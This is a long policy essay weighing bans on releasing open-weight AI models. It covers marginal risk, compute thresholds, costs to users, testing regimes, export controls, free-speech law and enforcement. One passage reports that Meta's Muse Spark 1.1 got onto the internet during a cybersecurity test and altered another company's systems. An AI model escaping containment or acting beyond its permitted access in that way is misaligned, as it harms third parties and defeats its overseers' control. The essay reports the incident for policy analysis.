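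The result can depend on what a new model is compared with. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would help an attacker far more than a search engine does, but almost no more than GLM-5.3 does. A regulator who compares each release with the one before could therefore approve a long series of small increases. If every release made attackers 10 per cent more effective than the last, ten releases would make them 2.6 times as effective, though no single release would look alarming. Comparing every release with the models that were public on a fixed date would avoid this problem, but it would eventually stop American companies from publishing models no more dangerous than ones already available from Beijing, which would burden users without protecting anyone.

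Kapoor and colleagues exclude AI takeover from their analysis as speculative, and they admit that their method cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. The question of how much risk open release adds still applies to loss of control. If closed developers will build a dangerous system first anyway, a release ban can prevent only the added danger of publishing one.

### The American decision to monitor

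The US government used marginal risk to decide against restrictions in July 2024. President Biden's executive order had required a study of open weights, and the NTIA (2024) considered three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency considered only the risks specific to open weights, not the risks of AI in general.

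The agency advised against restrictions only "at this time" and on "currently available systems", when Llama 3 was among the strongest open models, and did not find that open weights are safe. In passages quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it called the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify and said its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models. Its advice is therefore weak evidence against a ban on models far more capable than Llama 3.

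Its advice to keep monitoring open models is still relevant. CAISI, the American testing body, has done some of this monitoring by testing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but it published the results after anyone could download the models. Testing at that stage can inform decisions about later releases, but it can't undo a release that has already happened. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

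### Why thresholds soon catch ordinary models

A legislator who wants to forbid only some releases has to write down which ones. A limit on training compute is the easiest to write, but computation gets cheaper while the number in the statute stays the same. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²³ FLOP, the Center for AI Safety's threshold in 2023, would then take:

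10²³ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁸ seconds, or about 28,000 hours, at a cost of about $56,000

Real training wastes some of the chip's capacity, so the cost might be two or three times as high, but a university department could still pay it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, the same calculation gives $5.6 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. About 30 models had passed that level by 2025, and the thresholds proposed in 2023 would already have covered Llama 2.

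A compute limit also misses dangerous models that developers trained with little compute, for example by distillation. It treats a developer who removes virology from the training data the same as one who leaves it in, even though the first has made the model safer, perhaps at some commercial cost.

Fixed test scores become outdated in the same way, because ordinary models soon reach scores that only frontier models once reached. Toh and Jain add that a test no longer separates models once most of them score near the top, and that some models have seen the questions in training. A general exam also measures usefulness as much as danger, since a model that knows a lot of chemistry can help a pharmacist or a poisoner.

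Regulators could update the limits, but raising a limit to spare ordinary models would also allow models as dangerous as those previously banned, and lowering it because training has become more efficient would ban more harmless ones. Eventually no limit may work, because ordinary models will have become dangerous. GLM-5.3, for example, is both a strong hacking tool and a general coding model, so banning it for its hacking ability would also restrict its many legitimate uses.

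Toh and Jain would give most weight to tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help make biological weapons or copy itself to other computers. Under their scheme, high training compute could put a model under stricter rules, but a model would not be exempt just because its training used little compute. This would identify dangerous models better than any single number, provided the tests detect those abilities.

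### Prices and use

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 papers which found that open-weight models cost users 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. A start-up that spends $10,000 a month on an open model would therefore pay between $33,000 and $100,000 a month for a closed one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the difference to competition. Any company with servers can sell access to a published model, whereas the developer of a closed model controls who may sell it. Competition between hosts pushes the price of open models down towards the cost of computing.

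Many American companies depend on these lower prices. The start-up founders' letter of 22 July cited a survey of companies connected to Y Combinator. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), nearly half of respondents ran most of their products on open-weight models, usually through American hosts or on their own hardware. Nobody outside the group has verified the figure, and young software companies probably use open-weight models more than most businesses do.

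OpenRouter's figures point the same way. As Uren reported, open-weight models took 60 per cent of American demand on the service in August. Worldwide, according to Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 per cent of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025, and by April 2026 Chinese companies handled over 45 per cent of the weekly total. But a company that uses only OpenAI's models has little reason to go through OpenRouter, so the service probably overstates the national share. Cheap models also account for less money than traffic. If open-weight models handle 60 per cent of tokens at a fifth of the price, their share of spending is:

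(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 23 per cent

Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that hundreds of businesses would close at once if Americans lost access to Chinese models, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. That is probably an exaggeration even for a ban on use, since some companies could switch to American open models or pay more for closed ones. A ban on releases would not close any of them immediately, because they could keep running the models they have. The harm to them would grow over several years, as those models fell behind closed ones and closed developers no longer had to compete with free downloads.

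There is no reliable estimate of the total value of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred them from related fields. For example, they cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of GDP worldwide in the long run. Open-weight models might contribute more or less than that, and a ban on only the largest ones would lose only part of their value.

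### Owning a model

A company that rents a closed model has to accept the developer's terms, including limits on what the company may ask the model. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable. People who have the weights can decide for themselves. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen 2, which described reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as a complete lie. After someone fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of its original training time, it answered that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs. People can also use the weights to remove safeguards against violence, so a government can't easily protect one use and prevent the other.

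Owning a model also protects private information. The founders' letter mentions rural hospitals, factories and teams responding to cyberattacks, which can keep patient records, industrial data and passwords on their own systems. An individual may want the same privacy when asking about an illness or a marriage. When a company hosts the model, its customers have to trust any promise it makes not to store such conversations.

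Users can also lose access to closed models. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers regularly retire old models, which prevents researchers from repeating experiments. Government action can also cut off access. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone to comply with an export rule. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators told the administration that its unpredictable approach gave businesses more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A business that had downloaded one could keep running its copy even if the developer withdrew the model.

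The better the permitted models are, the less of this a ban would take away. A clinic that wants to summarise patient notes could probably do so with a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. An organisation that needs a model near the frontier and can't send its data to anyone else would lose more. Few individuals would lose the ability to run the largest models at home, because most don't have the hardware.

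### Regulating use instead of publication

Howard would avoid these losses by leaving publication legal. He distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying them in a system that affects the world. He argues that weights on a disk do nothing, so the law should place safety requirements on whoever deploys them. The Atlantic Council article makes a similar case for regulating "conduct, not code", through laws against fraud, theft of trade secrets and the supply of advanced chips to prohibited buyers.

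Penalizing dangerous uses of AI models, rather than banning open weights, would help deter careless businesses. A bank that connected GLM-5.3 to its payment system without testing it could be fined, regardless of who published the model. But penalties would do little to stop murderers, who are already breaking the law, or a system that escaped from someone who meant no harm. Stored model weights are harmless, but so is a vial of smallpox in a freezer, and governments still restrict who may have one because prosecution after an epidemic is too late.

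Howard's objection to rules on release is harder to answer. Anyone can fine-tune a published model within hours, so he concludes that a law requiring developers to confirm safety before release would block all large open models. A regulator could avoid blocking them all by asking whether each model would be tolerable with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Only models below some level of capability could pass that test, whatever their developers promised.

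### Testing every capable model

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposes requiring tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The requirement would cover sufficiently capable models from any country, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. An open model would be judged too dangerous or not by its test results, rather than assumed to be dangerous in advance.

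A common test would at least end an inconsistency that Özcan and colleagues describe. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few days later DeepSeek published an updated R1, which later outscored Opus 4 on an aggregate of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been safer, but no common rule required DeepSeek to test for this risk.

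National testing would not be enough, because people could download a dangerous model published in another country. Amodei acknowledges that even China would have to take part. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only after someone combines a model with new tools. Amodei is not a neutral judge of how strict the tests should be, since his company sells closed models and would benefit if open ones failed.

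The United States could begin by extending its voluntary review to open models, as MacCarthy recommends. His example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, when it was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from review just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

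Some people argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is true, but only the developer of a closed model can restore the safeguards afterwards. Reviewers of open models would therefore have to examine the most dangerous version an attacker could make, rather than the version the developer submits.

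The voluntary review's other weakness is that a company can refuse it. MacCarthy thinks it is voluntary in name only, since the administration can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. That threat may persuade Meta, but a company in Beijing that gives its weights away has much less to lose. MacCarthy would therefore make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market, which would turn the review into a requirement.

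The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on open models. It exempts most of their developers from some paperwork, but developers of models that pose systemic risk get no exemption and must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Özcan and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, acknowledges how hard it is to monitor published models. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

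These duties make a developer look for dangers while it can still keep the weights private. They lose most of their effect once the weights are released, because a developer can't report an attack it never hears about, there is little point in guarding a file it has given away, and a warning doesn't stop users who want to do harm.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want a choice of release methods, with most models staying fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to medical data. For other work, researchers could use a sandbox, a protected system for experimenting with a model without receiving its weights.

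Approved downloads depend on every recipient keeping the weights secret. Meta tried something similar with its first Llama model, which it announced on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers and officials. According to Björkegren, the weights leaked to the public on 3 March. Better vetting might have prevented the leak, but a single leak has the same effect as publication.

Sandboxes avoid this danger by keeping the weights in one place, but this also removes most of the advantages of ownership. A scientist might get enough access to study a model, but a hospital would again have to send its records to someone else, and a start-up would have nothing to sell. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

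Toh and Jain divide systems by purpose as well as danger. They would allow open weights for learning, add controls for research and development, and forbid public downloads of frontier systems. A system that meets the criteria for more than one tier goes in the strictest. This could restrict harmless models, because a small model offered for autonomous work would count as a frontier system. Its developer could avoid the rule by describing it as educational, unless the regulator checked what the model could do.

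### Tested releases in exchange for antitrust relief

The Manhattan Institute would try to replace Chinese models with American ones. Leading American companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes granting it if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers can't plan around American releases because they are irregular.

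Using antitrust relief to encourage open-weight releases would reduce the harm to businesses from restricting Chinese models, because businesses would have alternatives. It would not stop a developer that didn't want the relief from publishing a dangerous model, and it would make more capable models publicly available. The institute acknowledges that the releases would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It believes such models exist but calls the range narrow.

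GLM-5.3 may already have narrowed it further. To compete, an American model would have to be at least as good at programming, and much of what makes a model good at programming also helps it hack. An honest evaluator might therefore reject the models that could win customers back. The evaluator could defend passing them on the grounds that they add little risk once China has published something similar, but the safety test would then depend on what the least cautious developer had done.

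### Who has to prove what

Many opponents of a ban support a conditional one, even if they would not call it a ban, because they accept tests that can forbid a model's publication. The founders' letter says American developers should be free to publish unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Under that rule, the government could stop a release if it showed both.

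Özcan and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof and open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be controlled. Both rules would allow a harmless translation program and block a model that reliably guided novices through making a pandemic virus. They differ on the uncertain cases in between. Anthropic, for example, could not rule out that Opus 4.6 might help some states develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer could probably publish a similar open model under the founders' rule, but under the rule of Özcan and colleagues the developer would have to wait for evidence that the risks can be controlled.

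Uncertain cases will probably be common near the frontier, because tests can reveal a danger more easily than rule one out. If developers have to prove safety, few of the strongest models will qualify, and the condition will work much like an outright ban. Governments may have proof of danger only after an attack, which is a problem if the burden falls on them instead. Legislators could divide the burden by requiring the developer to pay for worst-case tests and the government to justify a refusal. They would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and opinion is divided even on clearer cases. Björkegren mentions a poll in which AI experts split over banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

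### If the harm is extinction

People who fear extinction reply that higher software bills and lost privacy are tiny compared with the death of everyone, so even a small chance of preventing it would justify a ban. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky has called open-sourcing AI "sheer catastrophe", according to Björkegren.

The reply depends on how much the ban changes the probability:

net benefit = reduction in the probability of extinction × loss from extinction − cost of the ban

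Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban costs the world $2 trillion over its lifetime. At $1 million per life, which is well below the value the US government uses to assess safety rules, the extinction of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, ignoring future generations.

| Effect of the ban on the probability of extinction | Expected benefit | Net benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|
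| Falls by 1 percentage point | $80 trillion | $78 trillion |
| Falls by 0.1 points | $8 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Falls by 0.025 points | $2 trillion | Zero |
| Falls by 0.01 points | $0.8 trillion | −$1.2 trillion |
| Does not change | Zero | −$2 trillion |
| Rises by 0.1 points | −$8 trillion | −$10 trillion |

A ban is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by one part in 4,000, so this is a serious reply to the objection that a ban is disproportionate. Someone who thinks a ban would clearly reduce the risk of extinction, even slightly, should not reject it over the price of tokens.

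But the total probability of extinction doesn't appear in the formula. A person who puts it at 20 per cent may still expect a release ban to change nothing, because a closed laboratory would build the fatal system first. The reply then supports a training ban, and a release ban would cost $2 trillion for no benefit. A person who puts the total at 1 per cent, but attributes all of it to published models, has much more reason to support a release ban.

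The reply is also weaker for smaller disasters. An attack that started a pandemic and killed 10 million people would cost $10 trillion on the same valuation, and the ban would have to lower its probability by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. Ordinary economic costs are therefore a much stronger objection to a ban meant to prevent such an attack than to one meant to prevent extinction.

Nobody can measure the change in probability directly. Björkegren looked for indirect evidence in the bond market, where long-term interest rates should in theory rise if investors expect either extreme abundance or extinction, since both make saving less worthwhile. Across 47 model releases, yields on long-dated US government bonds rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. This might mean that investors associate open models with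 more extreme futures, though it would not show whether they expected good or bad ones. Björkegren gives other possible explanations, such as companies borrowing to run their own models. The data are also limited, as Björkegren warns, and it would be unwise to base a law on them.

Even a ban that passes the test in the table may be worse than a lesser measure. Suppose the ban costs $2 trillion and lowers the probability by 0.1 points, while mandatory testing costs $0.5 trillion and lowers it by 0.09 points. The ban's net benefit is $6 trillion and testing's is $6.7 trillion, so testing is better. If testing lowered the probability by only 0.05 points, because it missed some dangerous models, its net benefit would be $3.5 trillion and the ban would be better.

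Some proponents would also count all the people who might live in the future, which could make the loss from extinction thousands of times larger. The $2 trillion would then hardly matter. But the same multiplier applies to the last row of the table, so a ban that slightly increased the danger would also be thousands of times worse. The case for a ban would therefore depend almost entirely on whether it would lower or raise the probability of extinction.

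## Whether a ban could be enforced

A ban lowers the probability of a catastrophe only if it stops people from training, publishing or running the models it covers. To release a model, a developer has to obtain chips, train the model and upload the weights. After that, a cloud company can host the model, a business can build on it, or someone can run a copy privately. A government can intervene at each of these points, but intervening usually gets harder as the weights spread.

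| Point of enforcement | Whom a government could stop | Who could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers that need thousands of advanced chips | Developers that smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to need fewer |
| Developer | Companies in its own territory | Companies elsewhere, unless their own governments act |
| Publishing site | Hugging Face and other sites under its laws | Foreign sites and people who pass on saved files |
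| Cloud host | Large domestic cloud companies | Foreign hosts, and customers who disguise the model |
| Business user | Companies with auditors and a reputation to lose | Companies that hide the model's origin or don't know it |
| Private copy | People whom investigators happen to catch | Nearly everyone else |

### Chips as an indirect route

The American government cannot ban Moonshot from publishing a model, but it can make training one harder. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips in other countries.

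In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit these rentals by announcing a rule on remote access to "super intelligence" chips, its term for advanced AI chips in general (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

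The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. A centre in another country that bought chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November and centres already serving such Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

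The limit still allows a lot of training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a Chinese company that rented 750 of them could reach the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill in:

10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 13 million seconds, or about five months

A model that needs ten times as much compute would take more than four years to train. The rule therefore restricts the largest training runs but not the smaller ones that several of the proposed bans would cover.

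Restricted chips also get past the controls on them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) mentions suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted advanced chips to China.

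A court might also strike down the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to tell companies export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also asked Congress to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough.

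FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued in 2025 that well-designed export controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers also improve their models through better algorithms, as DeepSeek has done. Both may be right. After four years of controls, Chinese developers still publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but nobody knows how much better those models would be without the controls.

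Chip controls restrict open-weight releases only indirectly, because they apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. They hinder Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max as much as Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they don't affect American developers. An American release ban would bind Amazon and Meta but not Moonshot, so a government that wanted to limit open-weight models everywhere would have a reason to use both measures.

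### How few developers there are

Supporters of a ban can point out that very few organisations would have to obey it. Scher and colleagues consider limits on training practical to verify because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. About ten companies in China, the United States and France publish most of the strongest open-weight models. These companies have offices, bank accounts and executives who could be prosecuted, and training a frontier model in secret would be harder for them than making illegal drugs is for a chemist. A government could make a release ban nearly as effective against companies in its own territory as any other serious criminal law.

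Critics reply that no single government has all ten companies in its territory. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American release ban would not have stopped either release. It would have removed American open-weight models and left the Chinese ones, which most users of the strongest models already prefer.

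But Beijing could stop Chinese developers. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses July 2026 reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls, which might limit the transfer of model weights abroad. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also says Beijing was considering restrictions that would cover open-weight models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke doubts that a cutoff is near and writes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

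If China did impose such controls, the objection about foreign developers would be much weaker. But Beijing's reasons might have little to do with safety. A government that wants to keep its best technology at home could forbid the export of a harmless model and allow the export of a dangerous one that no longer had much commercial value.

MacCarthy wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on dangerous models. He notes that the two countries already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and he thinks AI safety could be another narrow, technical interest they share. An agreement would also give enforcement agencies more time. During the twelve days between Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted launch and the release of its weights, inspectors with authority over Moonshot could have tested the model and stopped the release. American officials could also have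 tested it, but they could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

An agreement between the United States and China would not cover the French company Mistral, or anyone else outside the two countries who could afford to train a capable model by then. How many others there are will depend on how quickly training becomes cheaper.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on compute lets through more and more capable models. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training, would take four years later:

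10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is only slightly above the draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP, below which anyone may train a model without permission. It would fall below the threshold about two months later.

Newer estimates of the yearly rate vary widely, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The table shows how long the equivalent model would take to train, after four years, on the 16 H100s that the draft would let people keep unregistered.

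| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after four years | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | About two years |
| Twofold | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About six weeks |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | About nine days |
| Tenfold | 10²⁰ FLOP | Under two hours |

These figures assume that the methods work as well for small projects as for large ones, and that people with 16 chips can learn about them. Many improvements come from expensive experiments at large companies, which may not publish what they find. But DeepSeek has published many of its methods.

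Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up. But to preserve the two-year delay under a threefold annual fall, they would also have to reduce the number of unregistered chips people may own. After four years, that cap would drop from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one (16 ÷ 81), which is roughly the power of a good gaming graphics card, so inspectors would have to register home computers.

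Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low partly because they expect a given amount of training compute to produce more capable models by the time any agreement takes effect. Their proposed ban on research would slow these efficiency gains after that. If the compute needed to match a given model fell by only 1.2-fold a year, it would take about 25 years before a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today could be trained with 10²² FLOP. A limit on compute can therefore last for decades if research is effectively controlled, but perhaps only a few years if it isn't.

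None of the other proposals restricts research, so their thresholds would become less effective faster. Suppose the Sanders–Casar limit stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP for four years while the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. A developer could then stay just under the limit and train a model as good as one that takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The bill provides for yearly adjustments, but the head of the new department would have to measure the rate of decline correctly and then enforce the rule on many more developers.

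### Removing the files

A government that failed to stop a developer from releasing a model could target the site that hosts the weights. Hugging Face is an American company, and courts could make it delete a model within hours. But people would already have copied the files by then. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three hours and store it on one ordinary hard disk.

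Removing a model from Hugging Face would still deter casual users and stop the site from serving the millions of later downloads that popular models depend on. But a foreign site could keep offering the same files.

### What export law covers

Export rules generally do not stop an American developer from publishing weights, even though putting a file on a public website makes it available in every country. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology and software are generally outside the rules once somebody has published them without restrictions on passing them on.

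President Biden's administration kept this exemption when it wrote the first export control on model weights in January 2025. The control (classification number 4E091) applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a broad exclusion for models whose weights are public. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to certain foreign customers, but could have published the same weights without one. The Trump administration never enforced the control, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed it.

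The government has since used export law against closed models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through an unpublished letter, although the government normally prints its rules in the Federal Register. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic restored general access to one of the models on 1 July.

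Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis. The regulations apply when a company exports a controlled item or releases controlled technology to a foreigner, and according to Lawfare it is "far from clear" that using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concluded from recent regulations that giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is not a release either. Handing over the weights would much more clearly be an export or release, but published material is exempt. The government therefore has doubtful authority over access to closed models and, under present rules, almost none over weights already public.

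Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Given how the rules treat published files, the most promising points are those before publication. The government can restrict the chips that foreign developers need, and it could require a licence for unpublished weights, which would also help to prevent theft and private transfers.

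The Commerce Department could narrow its exemption from export controls so that the controls apply when a developer first publishes a dangerous model. This would effectively ban the model's release, but export controls are poorly suited to the purpose. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by making developers check the identity of everyone who downloads them. It also argues that they would do little about misuse inside the United States, where someone could use a model for a biological attack without exporting anything.

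### Whether publishing weights is free speech

Congress could pass a release ban without relying on export law, but opponents would challenge it on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. They would cite a 1990s dispute over the licence Americans needed to share encryption software with foreigners. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the dispute in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

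Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, or the paper explaining the method. Bernstein sued and won. The federal appeals court for the western states held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas in much the way mathematicians use equations. The court considered the code protected as speech even though it could also make a computer encrypt messages.

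The ruling never became binding, because the court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel. The State Department then settled and let Bernstein post his work. Two other appeals courts still adopted the ruling's reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the other held that it also protects a program that unlocked DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program because the order was aimed at what the program did and, in the court's view, affected speech only incidentally.

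Rozenshtein thinks weights have a much weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's code. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and understand the idea in it, but even an expert learns almost nothing by looking at billions of weights. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued that padlocks are not a form of speech just because handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

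One objection is that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that the law may protect scientific data even when nobody can read it directly. Rozenshtein answers that most people don't use weights this way. An article in Lawfare, by contrast, argues that language models as a whole have a "clear claim" to count as pure speech because developers build them out of expression and to produce expression. A court that agreed would uphold a ban only if the government had a compelling reason and restricted no more than necessary.

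Preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling reason. The government would have more trouble with the second requirement if it banned every model above a compute threshold, since many of them might be harmless. It could more easily defend a ban on models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities. So even on the view least favourable to regulators, the First Amendment would probably narrow a release ban without ruling it out.

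Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reached a similar conclusion about SB 1047. Its writers disagreed about whether California should pass the bill but agreed that the free-speech objection to it was "quite weak". No court has decided whether model weights are speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. When American governments license speech, those protections usually include clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a court. The unpublished letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a system.

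Two related rules might face more legal trouble than a release ban. MIRI's restrictions on research would stop scientists from publishing papers, and the Bernstein courts never doubted that a paper is speech. The US government could not avoid that problem by signing a treaty, because a treaty does not override the Constitution. The other rule, a ban on using the models, might interfere with what users want to write or read with them. Rozenshtein compares this to banning a video game, which the government may not do even though the game's machine-readable code is not itself protected. He adds that most people can use AI through closed or hosted models and so do not need the weights.

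### What the encryption dispute shows about enforcement

The encryption dispute is also a practical precedent, because encryption spread around the world despite the controls. The Atlantic Council article mentions the dispute as one of several cases in which Washington identified a misuse, blamed the technology and tried to prohibit it too early, though the effort did not end in an outright ban.

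The comparison with encryption software works well for files that people already have, since programs and model weights are both easy to copy. It is weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. A competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a description in a paper, with no special equipment, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Governments therefore have a better chance of preventing the next dangerous model than they had of preventing the next encryption program, as long as training remains expensive.

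### Hosts, and how much memory a model needs

If a dangerous model does get out, governments can try to stop people from running it. The largest models need so much memory that most users go through a cloud company. The memory for the weights alone is:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Using fewer bits per parameter usually reduces quality somewhat. The table compares the memory needed for a one-trillion-parameter model with the memory of 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for unregistered chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, for a total of 1,280.

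| Bits per parameter | Memory for one trillion parameters | H100s needed | Largest model that fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 2.56 trillion parameters |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 1.28 trillion parameters |
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 0.64 trillion parameters |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the real requirements are somewhat higher. Even so, someone with 16 H100s could run a trillion-parameter model at 4 or 8 bits without registering anything. That is consistent with MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running existing models, but a government could not use the same cap to enforce a ban on use. To keep a trillion-parameter model off unregistered hardware, it would have to set the limit at six H100s, and even that would not stop people from running a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one graphics card.

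A limit on AI chips would also miss people willing to wait for their answers. An ordinary server can hold the weights in its main memory and do the calculations without any AI chip. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which at 4 bits is 27.5 gigabytes of data. If a server's memory can supply 400 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most:

400 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 15 tokens per second

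That is faster than most people read. It would be much too slow for a company with thousands of customers, or for running hundreds of AI agents at once, but it might be fast enough for one patient person planning a biological attack.

Large-scale use of open-weight models requires data centres, which governments can find. This helps MacCarthy's plan to enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, likewise warns that policymakers may overrate chip controls and pay too little attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring.

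A cloud company can easily stop offering a banned model. Detecting the model is harder when a customer installs it on rented bare servers, because the company may see only that its chips are busy. To find the model, the company would have to inspect customers' files, which many hospitals and banks would refuse to allow, and a customer could fine-tune or rename the model so that it no longer matched the banned file.

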